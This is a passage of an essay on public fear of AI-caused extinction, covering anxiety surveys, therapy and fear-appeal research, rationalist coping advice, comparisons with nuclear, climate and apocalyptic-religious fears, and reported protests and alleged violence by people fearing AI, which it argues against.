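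Later coverage slightly exaggerated the result. A Thriveworks article about coping with AI anxiety, on a page that also invites readers to book a therapist, turned 21% into "roughly 1 in 4", though it is much closer to one in five. The Seattle television station KIRO 7 published the same article as news on September 23, with "1 in 4 Americans" in the headline (*Survey*, 2026). Anyone who read it then, two weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, could easily have thought the survey measured the reaction to his warning.

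The American Psychiatric Association's *Annual Mental Health Poll Finds Americans Anxious About Current Events, Personal Finances* (2026) gives a much higher figure. Morning Consult surveyed 2,201 adults for the association in April, and 53% were somewhat or very anxious about the impact of emerging technology, including AI, up from 44% a year earlier. The association represents psychiatrists, who have a professional interest in the subject, but the nine-point rise is too large to be sampling error. Neither survey included a question about extinction.

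Therapists' own accounts are more detailed but don't show how common the fear is. In February, *'I think I have AI anxiety'* (Blashki, 2026) described a patient who felt persistently uneasy about AI but did not have clinical anxiety. Blashki thought that an AI apocalypse was not an everyday concern for most people. In October, after the warnings, *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) quoted Candice Thompson, a Silicon Valley therapist who had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career and now discussed AI with clients regularly. Her practice is not typical, because many of her clients work in the industry. Other people's existential fear is of being useless rather than of dying. In Futurism's *AI Anxiety*, the Irish psychologist Elaine Ryan says people ask her, "Where do I fit now?"

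Jo recommends several treatments for anxiety about AI, mostly adapted from therapy for other kinds of anxiety, and says that few studies have tested them for this use. Some are poorly suited to a fear of extinction. In cognitive behavioral therapy, a patient might replace "AI will completely replace my job" with the thought that human judgment will still matter, but a therapist has no equally well-supported correction for "AI might kill everyone". Jo also suggests that anxious patients gradually start using AI for easy tasks, such as summarizing documents. This may help someone who is afraid of the software, but a good summary isn't evidence that a superintelligence would be safe, and it might even alarm the patient. Learning more about AI doesn't reliably reduce fear either, since some of the most frightened people are AI developers.

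Acceptance and commitment therapy looks more suitable because it does not require the therapist to settle the argument. Patients practice recognizing a frightening thought as a thought, then doing something they value anyway. Jo's advice to choose a few reliable sources and stop checking the news before bed also makes sense however large the risk is.

Some readers keep reading warnings about AI even though the warnings frighten them. Tangle's *Raised By a Doomer* (2026) describes a beautiful day in a London park that the writer could hardly enjoy after six months of seeing such warnings fill their social media feed. The writer found them frightening but reasoned that "if that was the price of staying informed, I'd pay it". After six months, though, another hour of warnings probably adds much more fear than information.

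### When fear leads to action

A *fear appeal* is a message that tries to change what people do by frightening them. According to the extended parallel process model, which Kim Witte published in 1992, people who hear one first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems serious, they consider whether the recommended step would work and whether they could carry it out. People who believe both try to reduce the danger. The rest try to reduce their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, deciding that the speaker is exaggerating, or making jokes.

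A Yale experiment that Howard Leventhal and colleagues published in 1965 shows how much a practical step can matter. Students read alarming material about tetanus that urged them to get vaccinated. Some also received a campus map and help planning a time to go, although most students presumably already knew where the health center was. About 28% of this group got the shot, compared with about 3% of those who received only the alarming material.

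The largest review of such research is a meta-analysis that Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues published in 2015. It combined 248 samples with about 27,000 people in total. They measured the effect of fear appeals on attitudes, intentions and behavior as

*d* = (average of the frightened group − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation

and found an average *d* of 0.29. An average person in the frightened group would then be further toward the recommended attitude or behavior than about 61% of the comparison group, instead of 50%. This is a small but useful effect. It was roughly twice as large when the message told people that they could take the recommended step or that it would work (about 0.4, against 0.2 without such a statement). Fear appeals also did better when they asked for something people need to do only once.

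Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, which counts against the part of Witte's model that predicts avoidance. But in 2013 Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues analyzed only experiments that varied both the threat and the effectiveness of the response and measured behavior. They found that a greater threat changed behavior only when people thought they could do something effective. Few experiments met these conditions, so the dispute is still open, but both analyses support giving people something useful to do.

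Most of this research is about health, where people can reduce their own risk. A smoker who quits is safer even if nobody else quits. People can't reduce their individual risk from a superintelligence in this way, because it would threaten everyone or no one. Only governments could impose the temporary ban that Coxon suggested, and most people who read his thread could do little except share it.

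Some warnings do include steps ordinary people can take. The historian Rutger Bregman ended his November 2026 video "Yes, you should panic about AI" by asking viewers to call their representatives, protest, donate to AI safety groups and talk to other people. Foster (2026), in *Do we really need to panic about AI?*, calls this a "ludicrous ending". He can't take seriously the idea that everyone may be dead within five years and that he should respond by calling his senator about regulations. He is sure he could make the call but doubts it would achieve anything, and it seems sillier the more frightening the video is.

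Foster has a point about how the request feels, but he probably underrates what it can achieve. Although one call is very unlikely to change a law, Congress's quick reaction to Coxon's thread suggests that public alarm does reach senators. Bregman's list might have been more persuasive if it had named a particular bill and explained how earlier campaigns had changed votes.

### Advice from the rationalist community

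Members of the rationalist community have been frightened of AI for longer than most people, and some have written about how to live with it. In April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was almost certain to lose and that people should try to help it "die with dignity". He measured dignity by how much someone improves the odds of survival on a logarithmic scale:

dignity gained = log₂(odds after) − log₂(odds before), where odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

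Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% gains about one unit, while raising it from 50% to 51% gains only about 0.06. Both changes add one percentage point and so save the same expected number of lives. The measure therefore doesn't help people decide where they can do the most good. It does give those who expect to fail a goal they can reach, which, in Witte's terms, restores some of their belief that their actions can work.

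Many readers still found the post crushing. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish replied that people should "play to your outs", a card-playing expression that means working out which cards could still win the game and playing as if you will draw them. He asked people to do the same work, but without accepting defeat.

Anna Salamon, who helped found a rationalist training center in Berkeley, had met people who put parts of their normal lives on hold because AI was an "emergency". She objected that the right response depends on how long the emergency will last. A person can skip sleep for a night to escape a fire, but someone who tries to live that way for five years will be useless long before the end. Another forum member, writing as Valentine, suggested that some readers had become hooked on thoughts of doom because these distracted them from older pain, and that they should deal with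 that pain first. This may be true of some people, but it isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

Nobody seems to have tested whether such advice helps. Some people in the field also want professional support from someone who understands their work. In *Nominate a therapist to be trained to work with AI researchers*, Ramaiz (2026) offers therapists a free course so that clients don't have to spend their first few sessions explaining their jobs.

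### What happened with nuclear war and climate change

In the early 1980s, many psychiatrists feared that the threat of nuclear war was damaging children. William Beardslee and John Mack reported in 1982 that many of the thousand or so American students they studied were deeply troubled, and that some doubted they would grow up. The students were not a random sample, and critics complained that the questions led them toward gloomy answers. The child psychiatrist Robert Coles, who spent years interviewing children, found that the fear was most common among those with prosperous, politically active parents.

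But in a large national survey that asked high school seniors the same question every year, the share who often worried about nuclear war roughly quadrupled between 1975 and 1982, to nearly a third. It is harder to tell whether the worry harmed them. A 2004 study by Kari Poikolainen and colleagues followed Finnish teenagers for five years and found that those who had often feared nuclear war were more likely to have a common mental disorder as young adults. The fear may have contributed, or it may have been an early sign that they were prone to anxiety.

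In a 1987 review of the research, the psychologist Susan Fiske found that ordinary American adults expected a nuclear war to be horrific but seldom thought about it and took little or no action. Antinuclear activists worried more and were more confident that their actions could make a difference, as Witte's model would later predict, though their confidence may have come from being active. The fear faded as relations between the superpowers improved, which suggests that it depended more on events than on people's ability to cope.

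Researchers have studied climate anxiety with larger samples. In Caroline Hickman's survey of young people, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. The AI scale has no such question about daily life. Susan Clayton and Bryan Karazsia's 2020 climate anxiety scale also includes questions about nightmares and difficulty having fun with family or friends. Asking the same questions about AI would presumably turn up some cases, since a 2010 account from LessWrong mentions nightmares over Roko's basilisk.

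Climate anxiety is associated with poorer wellbeing and more environmental action. In a 2022 study, Charles Ogunbode and colleagues surveyed over 12,000 people in 32 countries. More anxious people had worse mental wellbeing in 31 of the countries. In 24 countries they did more for the environment in their daily lives, but in only 12 were they more likely to be activists. The link with activism appeared mostly in richer democracies, where protest is safer and may be more likely to work.

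Activism might also protect people with climate anxiety from depression. In a 2022 study of 284 American students, Sarah Schwartz and colleagues found that those with more climate anxiety tended to have more symptoms of depression, but the link was weaker among students who took part in collective action. It was no weaker among those who took individual steps such as recycling. Working with others may relieve distress, or depressed students may lack the energy to take part. Like most research on climate anxiety, these studies surveyed people only once, so they can't show how long the distress lasts or whether it came before the action.

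If fear of AI works the same way, warnings will make many people somewhat unhappy and lead far fewer to act. People worried about AI can also take fewer everyday steps than people worried about the climate, who can at least insulate their homes. The threat from AI is also harder to track than the threat of nuclear war. A summit between two presidents could reassure people about nuclear war, but an uneventful year in AI would not reassure someone who expects a sudden takeover.

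### Whether to soften a warning

Some people who speak about AI in public believe there is a serious chance that it will kill their audience. Those who tone this down in the press could defend doing so by saying that the estimates are rough guesses, that most listeners can do almost nothing about the danger, and that a few will suffer badly. Speakers ought to hesitate before saying something that is certain to cause distress when they don't know whether it will do any good.

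People need honest estimates to make their own decisions, including how to vote, and a speaker who understates the danger to comfort them takes those decisions away from them. Understatement also misleads people who try to correct for it. If they expect experts to understate the danger, they may assume that an expert who sincerely estimates a 1% risk really believes it is 20%.

Medicine went through a similar argument. In a 1961 survey, about 90% of American doctors preferred not to tell patients they had cancer, mainly to protect them from despair. By 1979, 97% preferred to tell them. Doctors had better treatments to offer by then, but they had also come to believe patients had a right to know. Still, unlike someone posting about AI risk on X, a doctor tells one patient at a time, knows from experience how the disease usually develops, and can call the next day.

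The stronger case is for keeping the estimate and adding context. A speaker who believes the risk is 10% should say 10%, but can add that it is a personal guess, which years it covers, why other experts disagree and what a listener could usefully do this week. Research on fear appeals suggests that including a practical action would make the warning more effective.

A speaker who thinks ordinary people can do nothing has a harder task, because inventing a step to make the audience feel better would be dishonest. Such a speaker might do better to take the warning first to legislators and company boards, who have the power to act on it, and to answer plainly when anyone else asks.

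## Comparisons with apocalyptic religion, and the groups that went furthest

People who dismiss warnings about AI often compare them to religious prophecies of the end of the world, which have all failed so far. Some mean that the warnings are false, and others mean that believing them leads to fanaticism. Scholars of religion have written about the resemblance since the 2000s, but most of them make much weaker claims.

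### What scholars of religion studied

In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) compares the beliefs of AI optimists with early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief. He identifies three features of apocalyptic belief: people feel alienated in the world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect purified bodies to live in it. He finds all three in popular science books about AI, above all those by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both men see the body as a burden because it learns slowly and dies. They expect machines to surpass people soon, after which people will copy their minds into computers and live forever.

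Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, adds that these writers think technological evolution makes the change inevitable, much as ancient believers thought God had already planned it. He argues that religion affects how a society receives technology, and contrasts these writers with Japanese roboticists. In Japan's Buddhist and Shinto traditions an object can be sacred, so a robot can seem like a companion. He thinks the promises in these books deserve attention "whether or not they are plausible", and doesn't argue that they are false because they sound religious.

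Extinction warnings fit this pattern less well than Kurzweil's books do. Both include the claim that machines may soon surpass people, but the warnings promise no heaven, and people who campaign for a ban on superintelligence must think the disaster is avoidable. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) applies Geraci's work to the promise that technology will mend a broken world and extend life, which is a closer match. But some writers on AI risk have made both warnings and promises. Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper contains both the paperclip maximizer and the hope of an indefinite lifespan.

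The basilisk has a more direct link to the books Geraci studied. Moravec and Kurzweil thought future machines could resurrect the dead by simulating them, because a good enough copy of a mind would be the same person. Roko's argument needs the same assumption, but in his scenario the simulated people end up in something like hell.

The anthropologist Beth Singler studied the basilisk as *implicit religion*, meaning secular beliefs and commitments that work somewhat like a religion for people who may not consider themselves religious. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* examines how the basilisk draws on older religious arguments and how forum members reacted to it. Some members had noticed the likeness and said they had heard the same story in Sunday school.

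Singler later contributed to a collection that Geraci and Robinson present in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*. She compared a conference of about 60 transhumanists, who want technology to overcome limits such as aging and death, with discussions on LessWrong. She found hope at the conference and despair on the forum. She suggests that AI frightens people partly because it is "mind out of place", a mind where they don't expect to find one.

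She chose these cases to illustrate two attitudes, so they can't show how common either is. Much of her evidence of despair comes from Yudkowsky's reaction to Roko's post, and most respondents to the forum's 2016 survey rejected Roko's argument. She also quotes a Twitter user who said they would not have children if those children would suffer under a basilisk-like AI, but the user was answering a hypothetical question.

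Other writers make stronger claims. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* calls Roko and Way of the Future "literal" examples of religious belief. The description fits Way of the Future, which an engineer registered as a church to worship AI, but Roko wanted to change plans for an AI, not worship one. Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, compare AI research to a movement awaiting the end of an age, because human-level AI "always seems to be in the future". That reasoning was easier to defend in 2024 than in late 2026, when AI does a growing share of AI research.

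### From resemblance to falsehood

The argument that the resemblance discredits the warnings usually goes like this:

1. Fear of an AI catastrophe resembles apocalyptic religion.
2. Beliefs that resemble apocalyptic religion are usually false.
3. So the fear is probably misplaced.

AI-risk thinking partly resembles apocalyptic religion. Every prediction of human extinction so far has failed, but that record is a weaker guide to the danger than it seems. Nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction, so anyone checking the record would find only failures, however dangerous the world had been. The record does show that people can easily become certain of a date for bad reasons.

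Bayes' rule gives a way to decide how much the resemblance should count:

new odds = old odds × P(resemblance, if the warning is true) / P(resemblance, if the warning is false)

Suppose someone thinks an AI catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, or odds of 1 to 9, and then notices that the warnings sound religious. If false warnings are twice as likely as true ones to sound that way, the odds fall to 1 to 18, or about 5%. That is a large change, but it wouldn't justify ignoring the danger.

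How much a resemblance to apocalyptic religion counts against a warning depends on which features they share. Any accurate warning of extinction would describe the end of the world, sound urgent and ask people to act, so those features barely help to tell true warnings from false ones. A promise that only believers will survive, or a leader who claims to be the only one able to interpret the signs, would count much more heavily against a warning.

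*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* compares evangelical Christians, climate scientists and AI researchers. Climate scientists also predict disaster and ask people to live differently, but their case depends on physics and temperature records. The essay's specific concern is that religious stories may have led the philosopher Toby Ord to overrate the risk from AI relative to climate change. Readers can check this by examining Ord's reasons, but a resemblance to religion does not by itself show whether he is wrong.

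Defenders of the warnings reply that the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed an early version of the Big Bang theory, was a Catholic priest. The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it reminded him of Genesis, but it was right that the universe had a hot, dense beginning.

Critics can fairly reply that the origin of a belief can't refute an argument, but it affects how much weight other people's agreement deserves. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. When several actors gave the same wrong answer, participants went along with them about a third of the time, although they could see the right answer. Nobody can check predictions about AI just by looking, and someone whose friends, job and housing all come from the rationalist community has more to lose by disagreeing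 than Asch's participants did.

This is a reason not to treat the number of people who agree as evidence when they learned their views from each other. It applies to skeptics too, since someone whose salary depends on selling AI also has colleagues to please. But a reader who ignores everyone's agreement still has to assess the arguments, because social pressure can lead people to accept a true claim without evidence as easily as a false one.

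The version of the argument that concerns harm has a similar weakness, because apocalyptic groups behave very differently from each other. The Seventh-day Adventists, who grew out of a movement that expected Christ's return in 1844, run hospitals. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese group that also expected the end of the world, released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed more than a dozen people. The isolation of Aum's members and its leader's near-total control over them explain the difference better than its expectation of the end does.

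### When a predicted date passes

The widespread belief that a failed prophecy makes believers more fervent comes mostly from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their paid observers joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife. Martin said that aliens had warned her of a great flood on December 21, 1954, and would rescue her followers before it came. When neither the aliens nor the flood came, she announced that the group had spread so much light that the flood had been called off. According to the book, members who had avoided publicity then began eagerly seeking converts. Festinger explained this by *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which people can relieve by persuading others to agree with them.

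*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers to dispute most of this story. Well before the predicted date, the group had sought converts by writing to magazines, planning a book and pressing visiting teenagers to believe they were among the saved. Afterward the group broke up, and Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically".

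The researchers had also interfered. Riecken let members treat him as a spiritual authority they called Brother Henry. On the night the aliens were due, he mocked Martin's first explanation for their absence and walked out. When he came back and said his doubts were gone, she brightened and wrote the message about the light. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* notes that the researchers and their observers made up a third of the group.

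Kelly cites other studies, including two on the Jehovah's Witnesses, in which failed predictions reduced recruitment. He also thinks scholars have overestimated how many groups survive a failed prediction, because collapsed groups are harder to find and study.

The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin and her closest followers became more committed to UFOs in general. Gulyas also doubts that a flawed study does much damage to the concept of cognitive dissonance. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* argues that, if Kelly is right, Festinger's team behaved roughly as their own theory predicts, since they made a bold prediction, saw it fail and then campaigned to spread the theory.

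Martin's followers stopped believing in the flood but still believed in the aliens, and people who fear AI can similarly give up a date without giving up the fear. This is reasonable if the date was only a guess about timing. In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky's institute guessed that its own AI would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The guess was badly wrong, but the institute survived and largely reversed its aims, from building superintelligence as soon as possible to warning people about it. Its early record is a good reason to distrust its dates, but weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

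How forecasters change their dates is also informative. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should not be able to predict the direction of their own next revision:

today's estimate = the average of tomorrow's possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities

If a group postpones its predicted date by a year every year, anyone can predict the next delay, so the group must be ignoring something. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has not followed that pattern. It moved its dates later after publishing the story, then earlier again in 2026. A few revisions don't prove much, and people who simply follow the mood of their field would also revise in both directions. But the group published its measurements, which outsiders could check before the predicted date arrived.

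Most of these dates are for when AI will reach certain abilities, not for a catastrophe. Jacob Coxon did warn that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he did not say it would. Reaching 2031 safely therefore won't refute him the way the absence of a flood in December refuted Martin.

### Hunger strikes outside AI companies

In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco to demand that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi started another outside Google DeepMind's offices in London a few days later, and Denys Sheremet joined him. They asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise publicly to halt development of the company's most advanced models if the other major companies agreed to do the same. Trazzi stopped for medical reasons after about a week. Sheremet stopped after roughly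 two weeks and Reichstadter after about a month. Neither company met the demands at the time.

The strikers explained their motives in interviews and posts, so there is little doubt that they acted out of fear of AI. But Reichstadter was already used to drastic protest, having climbed a bridge in Washington in 2022 after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Someone with his fears but no history of activism would probably have chosen a less painful way to object.

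A hunger strike on a public sidewalk is generally lawful and endangers only the person fasting. Stop AI, a group Reichstadter helped found, has also blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police arrested several members for doing so. Blocking a door is illegal, but it is very different from attacking someone.

### The Zizians

The Zizians are a small group around Jack LaSota, a blogger known as Ziz who was once on the edges of the rationalist community. WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reports that investigators link six deaths to the group. The San Mateo Daily Journal (2026) lists the deaths. In 2022 a member died during an attack on the group's landlord in California, and someone later killed the landlord. The parents of another member, Michelle Zajko, died in a shooting in Pennsylvania. In January 2025 a Border Patrol agent and another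 Zizian died in a shootout on a Vermont highway.

The deaths are not in dispute, but responsibility for them was still largely alleged in early 2026. Seven members were awaiting trial in three states. One of them, Daniel Blank, got out on bail that February, according to Scolforo and Whittle's *‘Zizian’ cult member marked by beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity* (2026). The Maryland charges against LaSota, Zajko and Blank were for drugs, guns, trespassing and hindering a police officer, not murder, and the trial had been postponed to June. Seven Days quotes a prosecutor's statement that LaSota "appears to be the leader of an extremist group". A court would need evidence to decide whether she led the group in practice or ordered a killing.

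On her blog, LaSota described coming to believe that hostile AIs would torture her if she kept trying to save the world. This reverses Roko's basilisk, in which the AI punishes people who do too little to prevent disaster. She also argued that people should never give in to a threat, however much they suffer for resisting, so that nobody gains by making one.

This principle resembles the usual answer to the basilisk, which is to ignore its threat. But ignoring an imaginary AI harms no one, while meeting a landlord's or a police officer's demands with force can get people killed. Journalists have suggested that the principle helps explain the violence. It might, but her blog can't establish why someone else fired a gun years later.

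There are also more ordinary explanations. The group lived in trucks on the landlord's property and was in a dispute with him over unpaid rent. Prosecutors say his killer wanted to stop him from testifying about the 2022 attack. Several members had cut themselves off from their families. LaSota taught that the two halves of the brain could be separate people and encouraged experiments in letting one half sleep at a time. Exhausted people tend to make bad decisions. Members also held intense views about veganism and gender identity, so fear of AI was only part of what united them.

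The rationalist community still contributed, because LaSota found much of her vocabulary there and met some of her followers through it. But she had turned against its institutions by 2019, when she and others staged a masked protest at one of its retreats. Thousands of people also read the same posts without joining her.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The clearest case of alleged violence over the risk of human extinction from AI happened in San Francisco on April 10, 2026. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that, according to authorities, a 20-year-old Texan, Daniel Moreno-Gama, threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at about 4 a.m. and set an outside gate on fire. Less than an hour later, he allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, and threatened to burn it down.

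According to the federal complaint, as described in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), officers found him with kerosene, a lighter and an "anti-AI document". In it he allegedly wrote about humanity's "impending extinction" and his plan to kill Altman, and listed other AI executives. If he wrote the document, fear of extinction was at least part of his stated motive.

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his lawyer told a July hearing that his client had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. The court heard that his diagnosis would qualify him for diversion, which allows treatment instead of prosecution, though the defense wasn't asking for it at that point. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19.

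An FBI official called the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious". That doesn't contradict the defense, because people with psychosis can make plans. Their delusions often draw on whatever is in the news, so in another decade someone with the same illness might have focused on a different enemy. A trial is unlikely to establish whether the defendant would have attacked someone if he had never read about AI.

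A 2011 attack in Mexico also involved a story of technological catastrophe. A group called Individuals Tending to the Wild sent a bomb to a university near Mexico City, injuring two professors. In its statement, the group mentioned "grey goo", an imagined disaster in which tiny self-copying machines consume the planet, much as the paperclip maximizer does. The group opposed modern technology in general, so the scenario probably influenced its choice of target more than its decision to attack.

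### Whether the belief justifies violence

Some critics argue that violence follows logically from the warnings, because anyone who sincerely believes that a few companies are about to kill everyone should be willing to attack them. The main campaign groups reject this. PauseAI, which organizes protests for an international halt to the most advanced AI development, requires its protesters to be peaceful. Stop AI calls itself nonviolent, and in November 2025 it announced that one of its founders had assaulted a member and renounced nonviolence. It said it had warned the police and AI companies because the victim feared that the founder might get a weapon and use it against the companies' employees.

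In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky argued that governments should ban large AI training runs and be willing to bomb a data center that broke the ban. He was describing how states might enforce a treaty, though many readers took this as a call for violence. He has said that attacks by individuals would not stop AI and would make such a treaty harder to get. His proposal does not endorse such attacks, but one can reasonably find it reckless, since bombing another country's data center could start a war.

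The critics' argument also assumes that an attack would make people safer. Killing an executive would leave the company's models, staff and competitors in place, and would make the public less willing to listen to anyone with the same fears. Most people would consider murder wrong even if it did help, and a prediction about AI gives them no reason to change their minds.

Violence is also extremely rare among people who expect a catastrophe. Tens of millions of American voters think AI is likely to cause human extinction, and hardly any of them have attacked anyone. A warning heard by millions will still reach some people who are isolated, psychotic or under the influence of a controlling leader. Speakers can't screen their audience, but they can say plainly that violence would be wrong and wouldn't help. Friends and forum moderators can more easily notice when someone starts talking about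 weapons.
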